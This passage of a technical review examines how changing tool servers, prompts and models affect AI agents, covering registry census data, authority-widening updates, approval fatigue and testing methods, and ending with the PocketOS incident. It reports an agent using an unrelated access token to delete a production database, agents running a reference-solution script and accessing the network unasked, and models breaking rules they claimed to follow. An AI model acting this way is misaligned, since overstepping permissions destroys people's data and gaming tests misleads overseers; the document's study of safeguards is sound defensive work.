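The actual figure was 11.9%, because the same servers kept changing. Only 3.3% of servers had a new description within 30 days.

Changes also tend to come early. Kraishan found that among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a review at installation typically describes a server that changed the same day, but this is true only for people who install a server on the day it appears. Among the servers that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. A company that adopts an older server can therefore expect fewer changes to that server's entry.

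### What the registry cannot show

None of the 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. The "description" field summarizes the whole server in at most 100 characters, while the model reads a separate, often much longer description of each tool. A developer can add a tool, change its arguments or rewrite its instructions without changing the registry entry. Bharti therefore warns against taking an unchanged entry as a sign that the tools haven't changed.

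Evidence about the tools has to come from the servers themselves. Liu and colleagues found that developers on NPM had changed or removed more than half of their servers' initial tools by the latest version.

The 370 servers that moved to a different host are the most worrying cases in the census. An agent that follows the updated entry will send its requests to a machine the company may not have reviewed. Kraishan does not claim that any of these moves was malicious and expects most were routine migrations. But neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and the protocol does not notify anyone who has already installed the server.

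Kraishan recommends that the registry store tool definitions for each version, and that clients ask for consent again when the host changes. These requests would rarely interrupt users, since the host changed in only 441 of the 37,160 version changes in the census.

### Silent changes and security findings

Kraishan also scanned the servers' source code for patterns that suggest security weaknesses. Among 6,699 servers with several versions and available code, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding. For example, if 10% of the servers without a silent change had a serious finding, about 25% of the servers with a silent change would have one.

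The result does not show that silent changes make servers insecure. Kraishan suggests that a careless development process may cause both. Code size is another possible explanation, because larger code bases had more findings and the odds ratio does not adjust for size. Developers who released many versions also had more opportunities to reword their servers' descriptions. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, and only 56% were real.

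A silent change may still help a security team decide which servers to inspect first, because the team can see it without the source code. The change alone is not a sign of attack. The scanner found no hidden instructions to the model in the tool descriptions of 14,353 servers, although it could have missed disguised ones.

### An update that adds a power without breaking old calls

An honest developer can also give an agent more power by adding a feature. *SchemaCaps* describes an update to Desktop Commander, a tool server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, the tool "execute_command" accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added an optional "shell" argument, which selects the program that interprets the command.

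Every old call still works, so developers would normally call this update backward compatible. But the agent can now choose the interpreter, and the same text can do different things in different interpreters. If a company limited the agent to certain commands with one interpreter in mind, that restriction may no longer work as intended.

The study therefore separates two questions. The usual one is whether old calls still work. Let [S] be the set of calls that the old definition accepts, and [S′] the set that the new one accepts. The update is backward compatible if:

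[S] ⊆ [S′]

In words, the new definition accepts every call that the old one accepted.

The other question is whether the agent can do anything new. The study answers it by looking at arguments that carry authority, meaning that their values can determine what an action affects, where data goes, whose account the agent uses or how the action runs. Let π(S) be the set of all combinations of values that accepted calls can give to these arguments, with "left out" as one possible value. The update adds no authority if:

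π(S′) ⊆ π(S)

In words, every combination that is possible after the update was already possible before it. In the Desktop Commander example, the only possible value of "shell" used to be "left out", and now it can be any text. The update is backward compatible but widens the agent's authority. Other updates do the reverse, or both, or neither:

| | No new authority | New authority |
|---|---|---|
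| Old calls still work | The developer rewords a description | The developer adds an optional "shell" argument |
| Some old calls fail | The developer lowers the maximum number of search results | The developer requires a new argument that names the project to change |

A program cannot reliably tell from an argument's name whether the argument carries authority, so the proposed check assumes by default that every argument does. Users can mark harmless arguments, such as a page number, to avoid unnecessary questions.

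### How often compatible updates widened authority

To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers installed 604 releases of 39 tool servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. The servers included official reference servers and popular ones from other developers. Comparing successive releases, the researchers found 1,197 cases in which a tool's accepted inputs had changed. Every old call still worked in 580 of these cases, but in 412 of the 580, the tool began to accept a wider range of values for at least one argument or to accept arguments that its definition did not list.

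Many of the 412 changes may be harmless, since adding a page-number argument counts as a widening. To find the important ones, the researchers first used a program that flagged 84 changes because their argument names suggested real authority. Two researchers then labelled a set of arguments separately, and a third settled their disagreements. They confirmed 66 of the flagged changes and found ten that the program had missed, so at least 76 changes, or 13% of the compatible ones, added or widened real authority. The true number may be higher because the researchers looked for missed cases only among newly added arguments.

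All 84 flagged changes came from servers outside the official group, and two servers accounted for 62 of them. One of the two, which automates mobile phones, added arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. The study is good evidence that popular servers widen an agent's authority in this way, but the changes are too concentrated to show how common this is across all servers.

### Whether client software asks again

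The researchers also surveyed eight products in September 2026 and found none that asks for approval again when a tool's inputs widen. In a test with a server that changed during a session, the official MCP libraries for TypeScript and Python sent a call that used the new inputs without warning. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, links an approval to an identifier based on the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the inputs change. Vercel's AI SDK, a library for building agents, can report that a tool has changed, but only if the developer turns this check on. The security scanner mcp-scan compared tool descriptions and missed changes to the inputs.

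The evidence is weaker for the other three products because the researchers relied on documentation. According to its documentation, Claude Code's permission rules match tool names, which suggests that a rule still applies after a tool is updated. The researchers could not determine how Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor handle updates.

ChatGPT, which the survey did not cover, handles updates differently in company workspaces. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT saves a fixed copy of a server's tools and inputs after an administrator approves them. Later changes do not apply until an administrator reviews and publishes them. The administrator sees how existing actions have changed, and new actions are off by default.

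Public plugins follow a similar rule. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the developer jbrodriguez reported that a small change to one tool description had not reached users. A reply explained that even that change requires a new submission and review.

With this design, the model would not learn of a new "shell" argument before the review. But calls still go to the developer's live server, according to a reply in another forum thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*. If the handler's defaults change, as in the GitHub case from *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, the same call can have a new effect even though the definition is frozen. OpenAI says that ChatGPT does not notify administrators when a changed server needs review, so they may first hear of it from a user whose calls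 have failed.

### How many approvals each rule would require

The simplest safeguard is to pin the tool's definition, so that any change suspends the tool until somebody approves it again. The researchers counted how many new approvals this and three looser rules would have required for the releases in their sample:

| When to ask again | New approvals | Changes accepted without asking |
|---|---|---|
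| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 | Changes to the handler alone |
| The accepted inputs change | 1,197 | Changes to the handler or the descriptions |
| The inputs may give new authority (the SchemaCaps rule) | 645 | Changes to the handler or the descriptions, and tighter limits on inputs |
| Some old calls no longer work | 617 | Changes to the handler or the descriptions, and all 412 compatible widenings |

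These figures leave out 907 newly added tools, which would need approval under every rule.

The last two totals are close, but the two rules require approval for different updates. Of the 645 approvals under the SchemaCaps rule, 412 are for updates that the compatibility rule would allow without a prompt. Many of the compatibility rule's prompts are instead for updates that only restrict what an agent can do. Those updates may break something, but an approval prompt is a poor way to detect this.

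The SchemaCaps rule requires fewer approvals than full pinning, mainly because it ignores descriptions. Changes to a description or title alone account for 807 of the 2,004 approvals under full pinning. But a new description can change what the agent does, as the added note did in Liu and colleagues' train search. A team that adopts the SchemaCaps rule should therefore test its agent again after a description changes, even if the tool doesn't need new approval.

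The rule is also hard to implement correctly. In a test on 600 computer-generated changes, an earlier implementation silently accepted 27 of the 330 that added authority. The corrected implementation silently accepted none of them, but it still asked for approval on 46% of the changes that added no authority.

### Approval fatigue

The strongest objection to strict pinning is approval fatigue, the tendency of people who receive many requests to stop reading them. In the SchemaCaps sample, strict pinning would have produced 2,004 approval requests over 21 months, an average of 51 per server. At least 76 of them, or about 4%, would have involved new authority. The SchemaCaps rule would have reduced the total to 645, an average of 17 per server, and about 12% of those would have involved new authority. The researchers acknowledge that even 645 requests invite people to approve them automatically.

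Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe actions, so the high rate alone does not prove carelessness. For a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

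The fall over the session is consistent with approval fatigue, but people are probably more careful with their own work than the testers were in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. The results also come from Anthropic, which published them to promote an automated check that replaces most prompts and that it says blocked 89% of the same commands. The prompts were about individual actions, so it is uncertain how people would respond to a request about a changed tool.

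Independent evidence also suggests that some people approve agents' requests with little scrutiny. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee said there was no way to go through all the requests. However, 63.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at unexpected requests, which suggests that a rare question about a changed tool might get more attention than a routine prompt. These figures are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share who have become less careful is probably higher.

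Some users turn off the prompts completely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, for example by showing a command but not its effect on files. The reports cannot show how often prompts prevented harm, because they cover only incidents that occurred.

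Choosing "always allow" for one tool is a milder version of the same response. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that this reduces fatigue but silently widens what the user trusts. If the client identifies the tool only by its name, the approval also covers future versions of the tool.

Pinning is much less effective if every change prompts every user, because users tire of the prompts. If people noticed dangerous updates only as often as Anthropic's testers noticed dangerous commands, full pinning would stop about ten of the 76 updates that widened authority. A company can avoid prompting every user by keeping the approved version of an installed server and having one person review the changes before each upgrade. This delays security fixes, so the reviewer needs to handle those first.

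Reviewing several changes together may also lead people to read them more carefully. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans also invite disagreement about the best approach, so this comparison only weakly supports grouped reviews.

Bharti's results show that checking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would have found about 20% of the existing servers whose registry descriptions changed next, because few servers had changed their descriptions before. Bharti recommends computing a short fingerprint (a hash) of each description and checking the description again whenever its hash changes. A company can do the same with full tool definitions, which it can get from the servers it uses.

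### Checking a tool by its answers

A fingerprint of the definition does not reveal a change to the handler alone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, propose comparing the tool's answers instead:

1. When a company approves a tool, a program generates up to 512 valid test inputs, called probes, and records the tool's answers. It removes details that naturally vary, such as timestamps.
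2. Before the agent uses the tool later, the program secretly selects some of the probes and sends them again.
3. If the new answers differ too much from the recorded ones, the program refuses to use the tool.

Suppose that a changed tool answers differently on a share φ of inputs. If the program picks m probes at random, the chance that at least one of them reveals the difference is:

1 − (1 − φ)^m

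If a change affects 5% of inputs, the chance that at least one probe hits an affected input is about 34% with eight probes and 81% with 32. The program must also be strict enough to act on a difference that small. In one experiment, changes affecting 5% of inputs passed the original check on 14 of 22 tools. Stricter rules, which the researchers added after seeing the results, caught these changes when applied to all the probes.

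Chen and colleagues tried the method on an agent with 16 tasks, after replacing some tools with versions that had the same definitions but gave different answers. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without the check and in nine with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose probes never triggered the difference, so sending more of the same probes would not have helped. The agent's measured task success was 100% with and without the check, so a team watching only that score would have missed the wrong values.

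The researchers also looked for changes in real tools by sending the same probes to 59 tools on 16 servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools returned different answers even though the server versions were pinned. Three were weather tools with updated content, and one recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. The other three returned differently worded error messages after the researchers reinstalled the same version of the software, because reinstalling it brought in a newer version of a package it depends on. Keeping a server unchanged therefore requires pinning its dependencies as well as its own version.

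The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of the seven cases. Even if the tools were a random sample, there were only 59 of them, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 23%. The weather tools show that a different answer may be correct, and somebody then has to approve a new set of recorded answers. This could bring back some of the approval work that the looser rules avoid.

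ProbeID also works only if the tool was trustworthy when the company recorded its answers, and it cannot detect a side effect that leaves the answer unchanged, such as sending a copy of the data elsewhere. Each probe runs the tool, so a probe of "create_repository" would create a repository. Chen and colleagues therefore limited their tests on live servers to tools that only read information, and used isolated environments for tools that make changes.

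## AgentAssay: testing whether a change made an agent worse

To find out whether an agent still does its job as well after one of its tools changes, a team has to run the agent on some tasks and count the successes. Checking the tool's definition or answers does not show this. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a way to make the count reliable without making the runs too expensive.

### Why one passed run says little

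The same agent can do the same task differently each time. In one experiment from *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows* (2026), an agent built software pipelines for finding genetic variants. Its results were reliable, but it arranged the steps in ten different ways and used seven different sequences of operations.

The variation can also affect the outcome. Suppose the travel agent books the right flight in 90% of runs, and a new system prompt lowers this to 80%. A single test would usually miss the drop, because the worse version still passes four times out of five. Even if the team runs each version ten times, the worse one will do at least as well as the better one about 38% of the time.

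To plan a more reliable test, the team chooses two error rates. The significance level, α, is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The power, 1 − β, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed of each version is about:

n = [z_α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. The square roots reflect how much the results vary by chance. For a fall from 90% to 80%:

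n = [1.96 × √0.255 + 0.84 × √0.25]² / 0.10² ≈ 199

Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,774 runs of each version, nearly nine times as many, mainly because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs. Anthropic missed a fall of about three points when it first tested its length limits.

A team that cares only about falls can use a one-sided test, as Bhardwaj does, which reduces the first figure from 199 to 155. It can also spread the runs over many tasks, as long as both versions attempt the same ones. Testing 50 scenarios 100 times each would still cost $25,000 to $75,000, at the $5 to $15 that Bhardwaj assumes for a complex run.

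### Pass, fail or inconclusive

AgentAssay gives one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. Suppose a team requires a success rate of at least 85%, and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs. The observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate, runs from about 79% to 96%. Part of that range is below 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the lower limit rises to just above 85%, and the agent passes. The agent would fail if the whole interval were below 85%.

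When AgentAssay compares two versions of an agent, the new one fails only if its performance drops by at least a minimum amount the team has chosen and the drop is statistically significant. It passes if the drop is not significant and the test had enough runs to detect a drop of that minimum size. Any other result is inconclusive.

The minimum prevents a trivial loss from blocking a release, but it also limits the test's power in a way that Bhardwaj's proof does not handle correctly. If the minimum and the true fall are both ten points, the measured fall will be smaller than ten in about half of all comparisons. The new version will therefore fail only about half the time, however many runs the team does, although according to the proof the test should reach the chosen power, such as 90%. A team that wants to catch falls of ten points would need to set the minimum lower.

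If 50 scenarios are each tested at the 5% level, two or three would fail by chance even if nothing had changed. AgentAssay therefore applies a stricter standard when it tests many scenarios together, which reduces false alarms but requires more runs. In an automated release process, a failing result blocks the change and an inconclusive result goes to a person. A change that passes can go ahead if the tests also exercised enough of the agent's tools, decision paths and other features.

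### Stopping early

A team does not have to fix the number of runs in advance. AgentAssay uses the sequential probability ratio test, an established method that updates a score after each run and stops when the score crosses a limit. Suppose that a success rate of 90% is acceptable and 80% is not. A success is slightly more likely with an acceptable agent, while a failure is twice as likely with an unacceptable one. Each result therefore changes the score by a different amount:

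success: ln(0.80 / 0.90) = −0.118

failure: ln(0.20 / 0.10) = +0.693

With α = 5% and β = 10%, the agent passes when the score falls to −2.25 and fails when it rises to +2.89. It can pass after 20 successes in a row or fail after five failures in a row. Mixed results take longer because each failure cancels out about six successes. The test takes about 54 runs on average whether the agent's true success rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 102 for a test with a fixed number of runs. Bhardwaj reports 34 for the 80% case, but his formula gives 54.

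This saves about half the runs. But it compares the new version with a fixed standard rather than with the old version, so the team must already have a good estimate of the old version's success rate. For routine checks, Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per scenario, which he considers enough to detect falls of 15 percentage points or more. His formula for comparing two versions requires 77 runs of each to detect a fall from 90% to 75% with 80% power.

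### Behavioural fingerprints

Counting successes ignores most of what a trajectory contains. Two versions of the travel agent might both book the right flight, even though the new one makes six searches where the old one made two. AgentAssay therefore reduces each trajectory to a behavioural fingerprint of 14 numbers. These cover how often the agent used its tools, how many steps it took, the length of its final output, its errors and recoveries, and its cost. A statistical test called Hotelling's T² then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions:

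T² = (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) dᵀ S⁻¹ d

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, d is the list of differences between the two averages, and S describes how much the measurements vary and how they vary together. The less the number of searches varies from run to run, the more four extra searches count.

Success rates can miss actions that have nothing to do with the task. *AgentSpy* (2026) examined 88 combinations of task and model in which every run passed its tests. In 16 of them (18.2%), the agent did something unrelated to the task, most often accessing the network without being asked.

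But an agent's fingerprint can change without the agent getting worse. The genetics agent produced sound results by many routes, and a prompt that asks for shorter answers changes the fingerprint by design. The fingerprint also leaves out the values in each tool call, so comparing fingerprints could miss flights booked for the wrong day, as could Abbas and colleagues' comparison of outcome types.

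### Recorded runs and planted faults

The largest claimed savings come from reusing recorded runs, such as those from the agent's everyday work. AgentAssay can check these against a rule such as "confirm the price before paying" without running the agent again. It can also check pairs of runs, for example to see whether an answer stays the same when the agent receives the same documents in a different order. Checking a pair requires no new runs only if both are already recorded.

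A new version has no recorded runs, so, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, testing it for a regression requires running it, although recordings of the old version can serve as the baseline. He also proposes using earlier results to give the sequential test a head start. If those results came from the old version, they can count in the new version's favour before it has run. He calculates that a misleading head start could raise a 5% error rate to as much as 37%.

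AgentAssay also includes mutation testing, in which engineers plant faults in an agent to see whether their tests detect them. It offers 12 kinds of fault, each changing one component. For example, it can delete an instruction from the prompt, remove a tool, add misleading text to a tool's description, swap the model or cut the input short. The mutation score is the share of faulty versions that the tests detect.

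The mutation score leaves out altered versions that behave exactly like the original, such as a prompt with a harmless synonym. In practice, AgentAssay treats a version as equivalent to the original if repeated runs show no significant difference. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this can exclude faults the tests are too weak to detect, which raises the score. He does not report any mutation scores.

### The experiments and the claimed savings

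Bhardwaj tried the method on agents for online shopping, customer support and writing code. He used five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-Large-3, Llama-4-Maverick and Phi-4) and reports 7,605 runs at a total cost of $227. The first 5,250 runs measured how behaviour varied. He then compared five ways of checking for a regression, using four of the models and 25 repetitions of each check:

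| Method | Average runs per check | Average cost | Saving | Reported power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | None | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 77.6% | 0% |
| Sequential test and fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 79.5% | 86% |
| The same, with the number of runs adjusted to the agent's variability | 20.3 | $0.058 | 79.7% | 86% |
| Full system with recorded runs | 0 | $0 | 100% | 94% |

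The full system shows a 100% saving because it made no new runs. It analysed existing runs, whose cost the table leaves out. By Bhardwaj's own reasoning, such a check cannot show whether a new version is worse. In a separate worked example that includes new runs, he estimates that the cost would fall from $750 to $11.10, a saving of 98.5%. That estimate assumes, among other things, that a much cheaper model behaves enough like the real one to replace it in most of the runs.

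The 78% saving is also less informative than it looks. Every run in the comparison succeeded, so the sequential test always stopped after 22 runs. This explains why the savings were almost identical across agents and models, which Bhardwaj presents as a sign that the method works in different settings. An agent that sometimes fails would usually need more runs.

The power figures are even harder to interpret because Bhardwaj planted no regressions, though he says that experiments with them are in preparation. Tests that count successes scored 0% because there was no fall in success to detect. He credits the fingerprints with detecting subtle shifts in behaviour, but does not identify what caused those shifts. If nothing had changed between the runs he compared, the fingerprints' 86% would be a false alarm rate. The paper's text also gives 79% and 98% where its table gives 86% and 94%.

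The number of runs is also inconsistent. If Bhardwaj had run every repetition separately, the comparison would have taken about 40,000 runs, but his total leaves at most 2,355. Either the repetitions shared runs or the total counts something else. The agents were also very simple, averaging 106 to 561 tokens per run. The most expensive runs cost about a third of a cent, far below the $5 to $15 that makes testing unaffordable.

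Bhardwaj is the paper's only author, and he evaluated software that he wrote and promotes. On its download page, also titled *AgentAssay*, he calls it the first agent testing framework to deliver statistical guarantees without using up a team's token budget. No other group appears to have repeated the experiments. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) gives some support to the idea of fingerprints. Its fingerprints identified coding agents almost as well on tasks left out of the training data as on tasks included in it. This suggests that fingerprints capture an agent's habits, but it doesn't show that they reveal regressions.

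The inconclusive verdict and the sequential test are still worth adopting, because they rest on established statistics. The experiments do not show that AgentAssay can detect a real regression at the claimed cost.

### Testing components and their connections

A team can avoid some of the repeated runs by testing the parts of an agent that do not vary on their own. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services do this. They record the agent's trajectory, replace the model where necessary with a stand-in that returns scripted replies, and use a program to check which tools the agent called and with what arguments.

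One of their agents helps drivers. In one test, a customer gives a new phone number, and the program checks that the agent looks up the customer's record and updates it. In another, the replies are scripted through a vehicle check, and the real model takes over when the customer asks for winter tyres. The test passes if the agent lists the available appointments and books one for the right reason. Because the program checks actions rather than wording, engineers can translate the customer's message and reuse the test in other languages.

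The team first tests single components, then the connections between them, and finally the whole agent, stopping at the first stage that fails. This saves money and helps locate the fault. But a scripted reply cannot show how a new model or prompt would behave, because it replaces the part that would have changed. With the real model, results vary again, and a single pass is weak evidence that the agent works. The evidence for the benefits is also limited to two case studies and the observations of Kohl and colleagues, who acknowledge that they have not compared development with and without these tests.

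Replaying recorded tool answers can also cause false failures. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that reads a policy and a submission. If a new prompt makes the agent read them in the opposite order, a replay in the original order returns the wrong document, and the test fails even though the agent did nothing wrong. The paper proposes using a stand-in that chooses each answer based on the call's arguments and the simulated state of the system.

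Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, also test whether agents in multi-agent systems respect limits on which tools they may use. Across ten example systems, 23 of 248 attempts to provoke a forbidden tool call succeeded. They recommend such tests to supplement, not replace, tests of the whole task.

### Hiding the old version's tests

Passing tests mean less if a builder has fitted the agent to them. The risk grows when another AI agent writes the prompt, because it can keep rewording it until every test passes. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, therefore keeps some of the tests hidden:

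1. One coding agent turns a written specification into visible and hidden tests.
2. Another coding agent rewrites the prompt and tool descriptions until the visible tests pass.
3. When the specification changes, the coding agent starts from the old prompt and sees only the visible tests for the new version.
4. A program then runs the old version's tests for behaviour that should not have changed, and counts how many still pass.

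Rehan tried this on four agents, including one for customer support that must verify a customer's identity before changing an account. On average, the new versions passed 97% of the old tests. But that average covers only the seven successful builds out of 12 attempts. Most of the failed builds missed only one or two visible tests, often because repairing one behaviour broke another. The failed builds may therefore be the most likely to have lost old behaviour, so 97% is probably too high.

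The successful builds also passed only 78% of the hidden tests for the new specification. The method was better at preserving old behaviour than at making new behaviour work beyond the visible examples.

Unlike Bhardwaj, Rehan reports how many planted faults the tests detected. The faults included skipping the identity check and revealing private data. Of the faults that changed the agent's behaviour, the visible tests detected 86% to 100%, depending on the agent and version. One undetected fault let an agent that answers questions about data invent numbers, revealing a gap in its tests.

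The study did not measure how reliably an agent passes the same test. Rehan recommends ten runs of each ordinary test, and 50 runs without a failure for high-risk behaviour. An agent that fails almost 6% of the time could still pass 50 runs in a row. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the tests and the prompts, and it also ran the finished agents. If it misread the specification, the tests and prompts could share the mistake.

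### Comparing a new model with ordinary variation

A company that replaces an agent's model may first want to know whether the agent still behaves the same. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) proposes running the unchanged agent twice to measure its ordinary variation. The new model passes only if, on every measure, it differs from the old model by no more than this variation.

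The experiments covered three open-weight models in 5,760 runs. Each scenario was a multiple-choice decision in one of 12 regulated fields, such as whether to follow a rule when a manager wants to skip it. In the main comparison, all the models received the same role description and the same notes about past decisions. Running the same model again changed the rate of correct decisions by at most 0.8 percentage points.

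| Models swapped | Difference | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 points | 0.7 to 6.2 | Fail |
| Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 5.3 | Fail |
| GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.7 points | −1.8 to 3.5 | Pass |

A change can fail the test without making the agent worse. Switching from GLM to Gemma, for example, fails because compliance rises from 93.8% to 97.1%. A company looking for regressions would have to treat rises and falls differently.

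A pass does not prove equivalence either. The interval for GLM and DeepSeek includes differences of up to 3.5 points, which is more than the measured difference for the first pair, which failed. Negative flips can also occur when the averages are equal. A stricter design would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require the whole interval to stay within that limit, which would usually take more runs.

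The study also shows that asking an agent whether it will follow the rules is not enough. All three models expressed a strong commitment to compliance in every run, but broke the rules in 3% to 6% of the main runs. The description and notes raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two models, so the text and the model have to be tested together, as with the prompts for grading search results.

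### Gaps that the four designs share

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) concludes that there is still no comprehensive way to manage random variation across prompts, models, tools, memory and outside systems. Each of the four designs covers only part of the problem. AgentAssay plants faults in one component at a time, Rehan keeps the model fixed, and Kang and colleagues change the model but not the tools. Structural tests cover the connections an engineer thought to test. All four could miss a fault that appears only when a new model, an old harness rule and a reworded tool description are combined.

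Tools can also change after the test. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists changing outside services among the main differences between agents and the systems that conventional tests were designed for. If the operator of a tool server changes a default setting after a test, the result no longer applies to the agent in use. Recorded tool answers make this harder to detect, because the tests keep passing on the old answers. A team should record the tool versions with each result and update the recorded answers when a tool changes.

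Recorded runs contain only actions an agent has already taken. Suppose the new version of the travel agent cancels an existing booking before making another, which the old version never did. A stand-in built from recordings of the old version cannot respond realistically to the cancellation, because none of the recordings include it. Testers can find such an action only by running the new version in an environment where a cancellation does no harm.

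That environment can change what the agent does. In two of the tasks that *AgentSpy* examined, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash ran a script containing the reference solution instead of working out the answer. An agent in ordinary use would not have such a script, so success in the test is weak evidence of how well it would do in ordinary use. An agent might also act differently if it can tell that a customer or a payment is not real. None of the four studies measured this. Researchers could look for it by comparing the fingerprints of test runs with those of similar tasks in everyday use. Bhardwaj suggests monitoring fingerprints in use, but leaves the details to future work.

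## Agents that change live systems: PocketOS and Amazon

Companies usually test changes in staging, a copy of their system where mistakes should do no harm, before they change the live system, called production. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent doing a routine task in staging deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses.

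Restoring an earlier version of the agent could not have brought the data back. The database was on a server at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, so recovering it depended on which copies Railway had kept.

### How the agent reached the database

Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the founder of PocketOS posted the next day, gives the fullest account. The agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane describes these steps:

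1. During the task in staging, the agent ran into login details that did not match.
2. It looked for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
3. It used the token to send Railway a request to delete a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database.
4. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation.
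5. The backups attached to that volume disappeared from PocketOS's account.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the request, the token and the immediate deletion.

PocketOS and Railway disagree about the token. PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains, but the easiest way to set up a token gave it more access than that work required. Crane says that every Railway token has full access and that Railway never warned him this one could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab says that Railway offers narrower tokens, including some for a single project, but admits that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious.

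### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model writes such an explanation as it writes any other answer, from the text in its input, and a question that implies blame makes an apology more likely. The explanation can be plausible yet have little to do with what produced the action. Futurism similarly says that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis and is therefore not wholly reliable.

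One of the rules in the "confession" does not fit the case. It forbids destructive git commands, such as overwriting the shared history of a code project, unless the user asks for them. A request to Railway's API is not a git command. The agent argued, correctly, that deleting a volume was far worse, but this means the rule was incomplete, not that the agent had disobeyed it.

The request, the token's permissions and the effect are well documented. It is less certain that the agent mistook a production volume for a staging one, or that it meant the deletion to fix the login problem. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent judged deletion a reasonable step, but Railway's servers would normally receive only the request, not the agent's reasoning. The full trajectory up to the deletion would be better evidence, but Crane's post includes only the final command.

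### What Railway recovered

PocketOS first restarted from a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some new customers no longer had an account in the database, but the payment system kept billing them.

Railway restored the data that weekend. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team did so within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Crane confirmed the recovery, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes it as apparently complete. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, so most of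 the delay seems to have come from reaching someone who could fix the problem.

In his first post, Crane therefore wrongly treated the recent backups as lost, though with good reason. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. He adds that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, but does not say which copy his colleagues used.

Other customers cannot count on the same result. Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) had asked Railway, in *Postgress volume lost*, to recover a production volume deleted with the same API call. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the end of April, and may have got him more help than an ordinary support request would have.

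Even a complete recovery could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms, and PocketOS would still have had to merge the recovered database with whatever its customers had entered since the restart.

### Where a control would have stopped the deletion

Each link in the chain offered a chance to prevent or limit the damage:

| Link | Weakness | Control | Available at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
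| Task | The agent went from a login problem to a deletion nobody had requested | A person approves risky commands | Cursor advertised this |
| Token | The agent could read it in an unrelated file | Short-lived logins that leave no token on disk | Yes, through Railway's tool server |
| Permission | The token covered the whole account | A token limited to the work | In part |
| Shared resource | One token worked in both staging and production | Separate credentials for each | Yes |
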